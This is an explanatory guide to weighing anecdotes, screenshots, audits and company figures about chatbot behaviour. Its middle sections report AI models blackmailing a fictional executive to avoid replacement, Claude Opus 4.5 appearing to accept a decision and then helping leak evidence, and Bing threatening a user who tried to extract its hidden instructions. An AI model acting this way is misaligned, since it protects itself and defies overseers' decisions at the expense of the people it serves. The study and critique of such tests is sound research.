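# How to judge public claims about AI behaviour: anecdotes, screenshots, systematic tests and company figures

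## What a deployed AI model is and how disputes about its behaviour run

Public claims about AI behaviour are claims about what a chatbot or similar product does when people use it. Most start online, when someone posts that ChatGPT flatters its users or that Claude has become lazy, and supports the claim with a screenshot, a thread of complaints, a test or a statistic. Then the company or a sceptic disputes it. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, but hardly any of them can inspect the systems behind them, so people usually argue from evidence that outsiders have gathered piecemeal. Judging that evidence takes some knowledge of how the products work and a little probability.

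### What the user is talking to

Disputes about AI behaviour concern a deployed model, which is an AI model as the public uses it, including the software and instructions around it. Its core is the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that are used to predict what comes next in a text. To turn the weights into a chatbot, the operator (the company that runs the product) adds several layers on top.

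One layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps starts with one. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions don't apply to programmers who use Claude outside the apps. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use versions that are not in that documentation.

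The model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and settings. The harness determines which earlier messages reach the model, whether it can search the web, and how much "thinking" (intermediate text before the answer) it does. From outside, a change in the harness can look just like a change in the model. In spring 2026, for example, a lower default effort setting, a caching bug and a new system prompt instruction made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse for some users, as Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

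Some products also contain a router, a program that picks which of several models will answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept retraining the router on user behaviour, and a smaller model took over once a user reached a usage limit.

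That arrangement has changed. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described the default as "a single auto-switching system". By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that hard questions would not trigger a switch to more thinking for subscribers on two paid plans, though ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". Under the rules OpenAI gave in December 2026, people who all say they asked ChatGPT may have used different models. Someone on a free plan gets GPT-5.6 Luna, a paying subscriber may get GPT-6, and someone who uses up an allowance may continue with a third model.

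Model names are not much help in tracking changes to deployed models. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 without changing its name, and three days later withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It recorded both changes in its release notes, which most users have no reason to read.

Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is not reliable either. In September 2026 a content creator called Husk posted a clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode kept saying, despite being corrected, that "seventeen" contains three e's. It also named GPT-6 as its underlying model. According to Landymore (2026) in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. OpenAI had announced four days before the clip that the voice mode could use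 GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions. The clip is therefore evidence about ChatGPT's voice mode but provides almost none about GPT-6, the model viewers would have thought it discredited.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Even if all those layers stay fixed, the answers can differ because the text is generated partly at random. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run gives the same text.

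Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same request differently each time. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, put the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and further differences followed. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can determine which one the model picks. Once the company had made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Users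 of a consumer app generally control neither the temperature nor the load on the server.

Repeated answers to the same question can differ more in their sources than in their content. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' health questions to ChatGPT models, three times each in fresh sessions. With GPT-5.4 and web search on, two answers to the same question by the same route shared only about 17 to 18 per cent of their cited webpages. The medical concepts in the answers overlapped by roughly 60 per cent.

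Replies can also differ between accounts, because many products keep a memory of past conversations. In a TikTok trend that The News International covered in *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026), people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its farewell. The farewells drew on what the app remembered about each person. One mentioned "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in the user's history. A stranger who types the same sentence into a new account cannot get that reply, so failing to reproduce it doesn't show whether the original was real.

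Programmers can also reach a model directly through an interface called the API, without the consumer app. Researchers favour the API because they can send thousands of questions automatically. But it leaves out the app's own system prompt and much of its harness, and this affects results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app, with memory off and a fresh chat for every question. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and more consistent from run to run. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but lower in the app (90.8 against 93.9).

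Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate the app by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. Consistency fell to about the app's level, but the accuracy gap did not change. They could not confirm that the two routes used exactly the same weights, so some of the gap may come from the model itself.

The gap between API and app behaviour also has no predictable direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcing the delusion) through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the app showed more harmful behaviour. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through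 both the app and the API, found lower hostility scores through the API, although the researchers had expected safety restrictions to make the app milder. An API result is still evidence about the app, but somebody has to show that it applies there.

### The usual course of a dispute

Public disputes about AI behaviour tend to follow a familiar sequence, though steps may be missing or come in a different order. Somebody posts a striking exchange with a model, and it spreads. Other people try the same prompt and report what they get. The company replies with an explanation, a fix or both. Somebody runs an organised test, and at some point somebody, often the company, publishes a figure.

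Disputes about a chatbot's answer become needlessly confused when everyone tries the question for themselves. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain bad answer 2 per cent of the time. If 1,000 people ask the question once each, about 20 will get the bad answer and 980 will not, and both groups can post genuine screenshots. Even someone who asks ten times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the bad answer.

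Most of this happened with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft launched it on 7 February as a limited preview, and within two weeks users had posted disturbing exchanges with it. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists several. In one, the chatbot insisted that the date was February 2022 and demanded an apology from the user who had corrected it. In another, it threatened to expose the personal information of someone who had tried to extract its hidden instructions. It also told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other.

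Microsoft replied a little over a week after the launch in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It reported that 71 per cent of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up. It traced the strange replies to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to mirror the user's tone. The company wrote that this mirroring took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

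On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited all users to five turns per session (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*). Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, said that only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon loosened the caps a little, but while they were in place, outsiders could not hold the long chats in which the trouble had arisen, so they could not run an organised test of the original behaviour. Microsoft had not denied the exchanges but had argued that few people would encounter them. Neither post gave a rate for the behaviour itself.

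Disputes still follow this pattern. In July 2025, screenshots of antisemitic and conspiratorial posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went viral, and xAI reportedly returned to an earlier version, according to Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*. That summer, newspapers also described users drawn into delusions by long conversations with chatbots. The companies said they were working on the problem, and Kirgis and colleagues ran their test that autumn. The "seventeen" clip went viral and drew a company reply and press coverage, all within two days.

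Along the way these disputes throw up five kinds of evidence:

- A single transcript is the record of one exchange, as a screenshot, a share link or a log.
- Pooled user reports are many people's accounts of the same behaviour, in a forum thread, a survey or a complaints file.
- An audit is a planned test in which outsiders put a fixed set of questions to a model and grade the answers.
- Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training or from its hidden instructions.
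- Company figures are statistics that the operator computes from its own records of use.

### Base rates, denominators and the weight of evidence

In October 2026, Koebler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* that strangers were asking his technology news site for technical help, apparently because ChatGPT had sent them there. The site had received dozens of these messages over several months, but it gave no estimate of how often the referral happens, as EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) noted. Turning that count into a rate requires a denominator, the total against which to count the cases. Here that is perhaps all the conversations in which somebody asked ChatGPT for technical support. The resulting rate is the base rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs among all the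 relevant uses of the model. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a few dozen referrals could be consistent with a very low base rate, or with a higher one if most people who got the advice never wrote to the site.

Microsoft published a rare early figure for total use of Bing's chatbot. In *The New Bing and Edge*, Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft reported more than 45 million chats after the first month, at roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. If one session in 100,000 had gone badly wrong (an invented rate, since Microsoft published none), there would have been 150 alarming transcripts. That would be enough for weeks of press coverage, even though almost no users would have seen anything odd.

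The choice of denominator can make the same behaviour look negligible or nearly universal. If a fault occurs in one reply in 1,000, independently each time, it affects about one in 100 conversations of ten replies. A person who has five such conversations a week receives 2,600 replies in a year and has a 93 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault could accurately be described as affecting 0.1 per cent of replies, or more than nine in ten people who use the model this often for a year.

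The remaining tool concerns how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, takes a simple form when one states the belief as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone claims that since its last update a chatbot has refused a certain harmless question 60 per cent of the time. If the claim is false, the chatbot still refuses 10 per cent of the time, as it always has. A reader gives the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She opens a fresh chat, asks the question once, and the chatbot refuses. A refusal is 6 times as likely if the claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 60/10), so her odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. If the chatbot had answered normally, the ratio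 would have been 40/90 and her odds would have fallen to 1 to 9, or 10 per cent.

A second refusal would multiply the odds by six again, to 9 to 1, if the two tries are independent. Two tries in the same account with memory switched on may not be independent. Evidence that would have been just as likely to turn up if the claim were false has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, even if it is an alarming screenshot.

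## Working out what is being claimed

Readers have to decide which claim a screenshot is evidence for before they can put a likelihood ratio on it, and posts about chatbots tend to make several claims at once. In an invented example, someone tells a subscription app's chatbot that they want to cancel, and it answers, "After everything we've worked on together, you'd just leave?" They post a screenshot with the caption: "Ever since the update it keeps guilt-tripping me. They trained it to do this. It's desperate not to lose us."

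### Five claims in one post

The post makes five claims, and each needs different evidence. The existence claim is that the chatbot has done something at least once. The frequency claim is that it does so at a stated or implied rate ("keeps"). The other three claims compare the chatbot's behaviour with how it behaved before, name a cause and attribute a motive.

| Claim | What the post would mean | What would settle it |
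|---|---|---|
| Existence | The chatbot gave this reply at least once | One genuine and complete transcript |
| Frequency | It does this in a sizeable share of cancellation chats | A count in a representative sample of those chats |
| Comparison | It does this more than before the update, or more than a rival does | Two rates, from the same test on both versions or both products |
| Cause | The company's training produces the reply | An experiment that changes the training and leaves everything else alone |
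| Motive | The chatbot is after something, namely keeping its users | Behaviour in many unlike situations that the motive predicts and duller explanations do not |

A genuine screenshot proves that the chatbot has guilt-tripped a customer, but it is very weak evidence of how often this happens or whether it has become more common since the update. If a million people try to cancel in a month, a chatbot that guilt-trips one in ten of them produces 100,000 such replies, and one that guilt-trips one in 10,000 still produces 100. Someone would almost certainly post one in either case, so the screenshot barely helps to distinguish between the two rates. Complaints may also have multiplied since the update only because a price rise made more people cancel.

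To find the cause, a programmer could send the same messages to the same model with and without the app's system prompt. If the pleading disappears without the prompt, the caption is wrong about training, though the company is just as responsible. Somebody might also get the chatbot to print a hidden instruction to discourage cancellations. That would establish that the instruction exists, but showing that it produced this reply would still take an experiment.

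Claims about motive are the hardest of the five to judge. Customer-service scripts are full of lines meant to keep people from leaving, and a model trained on them may produce one whenever a chat looks like a cancellation. A chatbot that aimed to keep its users should also try to do so where no script exists, for instance by unfairly criticising a free rival when someone asks for a comparison. If it readily recommends the rival, that is evidence against the motive claim.

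### What a model can do and what it tends to do

People switch between these claims when they argue. When challenged on the word "keeps", the poster points back to the screenshot. A sceptic asks the chatbot once, gets a polite goodbye and says this refutes the screenshot.

One genuine success shows that a behaviour is possible. Failures to produce it can refute a claim about how often it happens, but they are weak evidence that it never happens unless the search was thorough. If a behaviour occurs at rate *p*, independently on each try, the chance of not seeing it in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance of not seeing it in a hundred tries, and it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The same hundred failures would be strong evidence against a claim that it happens one time in ten, because the chance of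 a hundred failures in a row at that rate is about 1 in 38,000.

A thorough search also has to cover the right conditions. Microsoft said the Bing chatbot's problems arose in long chats, so testing it with 3,000 chats of one question each might have revealed none of them.

A successful demonstration shows only that a behaviour is possible under the conditions that produced it. Anyone can get a chatbot to write a threat by asking for one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the commands that would do so, or it might be able to prevent shutdown when told to but never try otherwise.

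An experimenter who builds a special situation measures only one of the two factors that determine how often it leads to trouble in practice:

rate in everyday use = share of uses that present the situation × rate within the situation

### The blackmail study

The best-known case of confusion between those rates began in June 2025, when Anthropic and academic collaborators published *Agentic Misalignment*. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, the researchers gave each of 16 models access to the email of an invented company and a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a "global perspective" and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. Other details ruled out milder options. For example, the decision-makers were unavailable, and writing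 to them would not change their minds.

A response counted as blackmail only if it passed two checks. The first used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the grader, which is the person or AI model that decides whether an answer is a case of the behaviour. The second was an automatic text search for the right email address and threatening words.

All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) added Gemini 2.5 Flash at 96 per cent and Grok 3 Beta at 80 per cent, and gave DeepSeek-R1's 79 per cent as the lowest rate, though it was the lowest only among the five models in the article. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* lists much lower rates from adapted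 versions of the test: 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for its o4-mini.

The study therefore showed that the behaviour can occur, and it measured how often it occurred within the scenario. It also provided some evidence about cause. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The researchers also came close to claiming a motive, writing that the models had not stumbled into the behaviour but "calculated it as the optimal path". They could support this with the text that models wrote before acting. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called the plan "risky and unethical" and then argued for it anyway.

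The researchers cautioned that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", that real deployments usually offer better alternatives, and that they had seen no such behaviour outside the laboratory. But they thought that similar results across companies pointed to a fundamental risk in AI agents. If one session in a million put an agent in a similarly constrained situation (an invented figure), a 96 per cent blackmail rate in those sessions would produce about one attempt per million sessions overall.

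News reports left out much of this. A month earlier, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 had described a similar test, and Fortune (2025) noted headlines claiming that the model "will scheme". Gadget Review's *Claude Opus 4 Blackmails Engineers When Threatened With Shutdown* told readers that "Your AI assistant just learned to leverage human secrets against you." After the June study, Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported that 96 per cent of top AI models had chosen blackmail, but the figure was one model's rate over many runs. Nearly a year later, Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users", although the victim was a fictional executive.

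People on both sides also overreached on television. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail scenario, though, the researchers had handed over the email themselves. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, replied that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get their result, and that a year later nobody had seen the behaviour "in the wild". If he is right about the number of reworkings, that is a good reason to doubt that models tend to do this, but it doesn't refute the existence claim. The lack of real cases is also some evidence, but how much depends on whether anyone would hear of one, since people being blackmailed over an affair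 have a strong reason to keep quiet.

### The critique and the replies

Summerfield and colleagues made the most thorough case against research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to sign. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers recorded such feats without counting everything else she signed. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented all his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

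They see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Accounts usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also object that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition, which is a comparison run without the suspected cause. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, found that they did, and warned of models that hide their abilities. The result fits equally well with models simply following instructions. A menacing scenario can make this ordinary explanation harder to notice. When a model is given conflicting instructions about shutting down, its wavering looks like self-preservation, but a model told to recommend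 one dessert and then told that another is better may waver in the same way.

Their last complaint is about mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs and wishes to a model. One report used "pretending" and related words 137 times. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage.

The blackmail study holds up better than some of the others. Summerfield and colleagues write that its authors "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario blocked other ways out, but the authors said so openly, and Nolan quoted them in June 2025. The study also had a control, and its result recurred in 96 per cent of runs, so it was not a fluke. The remaining objection is that the scenario was too contrived to show what models tend to do.

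A contrived case can still be a useful warning. If a company believes that its safety training stops a model from ever blackmailing anyone, a single counterexample proves it wrong. The company can then limit what the model may read and send before an ordinary customer encounters the problem. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can flag worst cases, but they argue that judging the size of a risk requires measuring how often the behaviour recurs. They also argue that a model which misbehaves only on instruction is less worrying than one which forms bad goals unprompted.

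Their point about actors is weaker than it looks, because users deal with the character, and if the character controls an email account, its threats arrive in a real inbox. It is also hard to define deception without saying that the deceiver believes one thing and conveys another. There is also little sign that the wording by itself misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed 815 responses from American readers of articles about AI. Some articles used phrases such as "how they think", and others described the same systems in neutral terms. The difference had no substantial effect on readers' views, whereas articles warning of AI's dangers did shift them. The experiment covered a single reading session, so it cannot rule out a slow effect over years. Still, a news story that omits the scenario probably misleads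 readers more than one that uses the verb "chose".

### What later experiments added

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did some of what the critics had asked for by testing rival explanations of the blackmail. One was that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They came to favour another, that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost nothing about acting through tools, so in the scenario the model fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it had been trained on. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These results make it less likely that the blackmail came from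 a settled wish to survive, and more likely that the model was doing something like acting out a plot.

The same work shows that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, and Anthropic says it has eliminated the behaviour. But Anthropic had trained two of the models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the blackmail score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Training a model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas, which looks nothing like the test, improved results on both the test and the audits. Even so, the researchers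 wrote that Opus 4.5's zero "reflects performance on our current eval suite" and does not guarantee how the model will behave outside it.

A different scenario soon bore them out. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation in which Opus 4.5 worked inside a fictional Anthropic and found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and decided to release the model anyway. Claude told him it respected his decision, then helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Aengus Lynch, who led both this research and the blackmail study, called it "clearly an example of AI out of control". Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Claude's instructions included the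 line "do the right thing, even when it's hard", so Claude may have been obeying them. Either way, Opus 4.5 worked against its employer's decision in the simulation, so the zero can't be taken to mean that it never does.

Measuring an AI's tendency to behave in a certain way will require testing it in many more situations. *SchemeArena* (2026), which tests AI agents under systematically varied conditions, notes that earlier evaluations of scheming used a few dozen scenarios at most, too few to isolate the effect of any one factor. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered incidents from posts on X, also calls for more evidence on tendency, but maintains that the laboratory findings are a real cause for concern.

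### Answers produced to be shown

Ordinary users also run contrived tests, often for fun. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating at least one small rock a day, and several chatbots insisted that "strawberry" contains two r's. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that such answers are, in a sense, correct. On this view, people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something funny to show others, so a sensible reply would disappoint them. The joke depends on imagining a naive user who might take the advice.

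Sarkar wants researchers to stop presenting these answers as examples of AI failure, because they draw attention away from serious harms and make the subject look frivolous. He is right about frequency. He quotes Google's statement that "practically no one" had asked the rock question before the screenshots spread, so hardly anyone was at risk of getting that answer to a sincere question.

The opposing view is that odd failures expose real weaknesses. Sarkar's own examples include a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who coined "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved hard mathematics problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. This view is stronger on whether the weaknesses exist and what causes the failures. The wish for a joke explains why somebody typed the question and posted the reply, but not why the tool gave that reply. The rock advice came from a satirical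 article in The Onion and the glue advice from a joke on Reddit. A search tool that presents jokes as advice could do the same with a question about medicine, where the error would be harder to spot. Sarkar concedes that less obvious mistakes can mislead people, and leaves them for later work.

So a stupid answer is a reasonable place to start looking for a fault, provided that somebody then tries questions people really ask. People don't usually need a chatbot to count e's, as in the "seventeen" clip, but somebody could check whether ChatGPT's voice mode also keeps giving a wrong train time after a caller corrects it.

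## Checking whether a screenshot is genuine and complete

An existence claim needs a genuine and complete transcript, but people usually share an image, which may be fake or may leave out whatever explains the reply. It saves time to check first whether the image is real, then whether it shows the whole conversation, and then which product, version and settings produced the reply, and when. Someone who starts by retyping the prompt may waste time trying to reproduce a fake reply.

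### The image and what lies outside it

Faking a chatbot screenshot takes almost no skill. Desktop browsers include developer tools that let a user change the text on a loaded page. The change affects only that user's copy and normally disappears when the page reloads, but a screenshot taken before then has the right fonts, colours and buttons. The technology site MakeUseOf, which published a real and a fake ChatGPT exchange side by side, advises readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced parts of the page. Those flaws reveal clumsy work in an image editor, but an edit in the browser need not leave any, so their absence is very weak evidence that the text is real.

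It helps to find whoever first posted the image and ask for a better record, such as a link to the chat. A refusal is weak evidence that the image is misleading, since the rest of the chat may be private. People who use a chatbot through their employer may also be unable to share a public link. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that only members of the same workspace can open links from business accounts, and Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude.

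A genuine screenshot can still mislead if it leaves out earlier messages. If someone types "From now on, answer as a bitter robot" and then asks about the weather, a screenshot of only the weather question and the reply can make an insult look unprovoked. ChatGPT's custom instructions, which a user writes once and which then apply to every conversation, can have the same effect without appearing in the chat. On most paid plans, they can be up to 5,000 characters long.

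Memory is harder to rule out because even the account's owner may not know what shaped a reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It sometimes lists its sources below an answer, but the list may be incomplete.

The image should also show which product was used, or viewers may blame the wrong model, as could easily happen with the "seventeen" clip. A useful record shows the model menu, the date, whether web search was on, and whether the person used the app or the API.

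### Forms of record

The table runs roughly from the weakest record to the strongest.

| Record | What it rules out | What may still be false or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped image | Almost nothing | The text itself, earlier turns, product, date |
| Full image of the whole chat | A misleading crop | Edited text; instructions, memory and files |
| Screen recording that reloads the page and scrolls through the chat | A simple edit in the browser | A doctored video; any settings the person doesn't open on camera |
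| Share link | Edited text, if the page is on the company's own site | Custom instructions, memory, files, and sometimes earlier turns |
| Exported log | Missing turns and, for ChatGPT, missing custom instructions | Changes made to the file after download |
| Company log | Nearly everything, for those who can read it | Whatever the company chooses not to release |

A share link is good evidence of authenticity because the company's own server supplies the page, but its completeness depends on the product. A ChatGPT link can cover a single response, and it leaves out the custom instructions and the list of memory sources. Google's chatbot, Gemini, lets users share either one prompt and its response or the entire chat. Gemini users can also build a "Gem", a version of the chatbot with its own standing instructions. According to Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*, they can share a Gem chat with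 or without those instructions.

A shared link to a Claude chat includes every message sent before it was shared, but Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* notes that attached files and the raw data from connected tools stay hidden. If someone attached a file containing the line "If the user asks for a summary, reply that you hate them" and Claude obeyed it, the shared page would show a harmless request followed by a hateful answer, without the instruction that caused it.

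Owners can also update the shared copy or turn off its link, so anyone who relies on the link should save the page and note the date, and shouldn't treat a dead link as a sign of forgery.

An exported log is more complete than a share link but easier to forge, because it is a file on the user's own computer. It is best to use both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that the export includes the user's custom instructions. The export also lists the ID of each shared link and its conversation, so a journalist can compare the file with the page on OpenAI's site. If the two match word for word, the conversation is genuine, but anything that appears only in the file could still have been forged.

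### Trying to get the same reply again

The best starting point for reproducing a chat is a share link that lets visitors continue it, as ChatGPT's does, because the new attempt then begins from the same earlier messages (Claude's links are view-only, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*). Without such a link, the tester should copy the prompt exactly, choose the same product, model and settings, and open a fresh chat with memory off. Even a "temporary" ChatGPT chat can use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it begins. It also helps to set the number of tries in advance and keep every result, including the dull ones.

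If someone can reproduce the reply, the original screenshot hardly matters, because they now have their own record of the same behaviour and know what came before it. Search tools are a partial exception because they may find news coverage of an earlier mistake and repeat it, so reproducing the reply doesn't always show that the first screenshot was real.

If a tester can't reproduce the reply, that failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the screenshot may still be genuine. The model may give that reply only rarely, the original account may have had a memory or an instruction that the tester's account lacks, or the company may have changed the model or fixed the fault after the post spread.

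Failing to reproduce a screenshot can be weak evidence that it is fake. Suppose a reader thinks a screenshot is as likely to be real as fake, and that a real reply of this kind would turn up in 2 per cent of tries, while a fake one never would. If the screenshot is real, there is still an 82 per cent chance that ten tries would all fail, so ten failures lower her estimate that it is real only from 50 to 45 per cent. A hundred failures would lower it to 12 per cent, but only to 36 per cent if there is an even chance that the company has since fixed a real fault.

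A company may fix an error before others can reproduce it. In May 2025 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, gave the answer "No, it is not 2025". Google fixed the error late on 29 May, according to Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024*. Anyone who asked the same question the next day and got the right year might have concluded that the screenshots were fake. The search analyst Lily Ray described Google as fixing such glitches individually. If she is right, someone testing after a fix should also try related questions, such as what year it will be in six months, because the fix may not cover them.

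### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

A year earlier, the same product had set off the best-known dispute over real and faked screenshots. Google announced in mid-May 2024 that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and about a week later users began posting strange answers. On 24 May, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he had heard that AI companies internally use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot.

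Reporters had trouble telling which answers were real. The business news site Quartz reported as fact that AI Overviews had given the advice about glue and rocks, suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and told someone with a rattlesnake bite to cut the wound or try to suck out the venom.

Liz Reid, a Google vice president, replied in a blog post on 30 May and conceded that the rock and glue answers were genuine. She explained that AI Overviews had found the satirical rock article on the website of a geological software company, which had republished it.

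In the post, Google also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some were obvious jokes. Others showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and Google stated that these overviews "never appeared". That seems to cover the bridge answer. Google did not mention the rattlesnake answer, so the post left open whether that one was real.

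Outsiders could not check Google's claim that screenshots had been faked, because only Google had the logs, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Its denial still deserves some weight, because it admitted to the two most mocked answers in the same post, and a flat denial would have been risky if anyone could produce a better record than a screenshot. *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*, a report on the trade site The Decoder, went further than Google had by saying that Google called "most" of the shared screenshots fake. Even a very large number of fakes could be a minority of the screenshots shared.

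Google advised anyone who came across the screenshots to run the search themselves. This was poor advice for spotting fakes, because the same post announced more than a dozen technical changes. Google had limited the use of satire and users' posts, and had stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. A normal result could therefore mean either that the screenshot was fake or that Google had since fixed the fault. A search could still confirm a genuine case if the fault remained, as some apparently did. On 12 June, the Fortune article *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still listed glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation".

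The only figure in the post was that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This covers only the violations that Google found, and only overviews that were "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", a much narrower group than wrong answers. Google did not say whether the glue advice counted. The figure also can't be turned into the share of searches that went wrong, because it is based on unique queries, and a question that a million people ask presumably counts once. All Google wrote about accuracy was that AI Overviews were on a par with featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page, and it gave no rate for either.

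### The hostile Gemini reply

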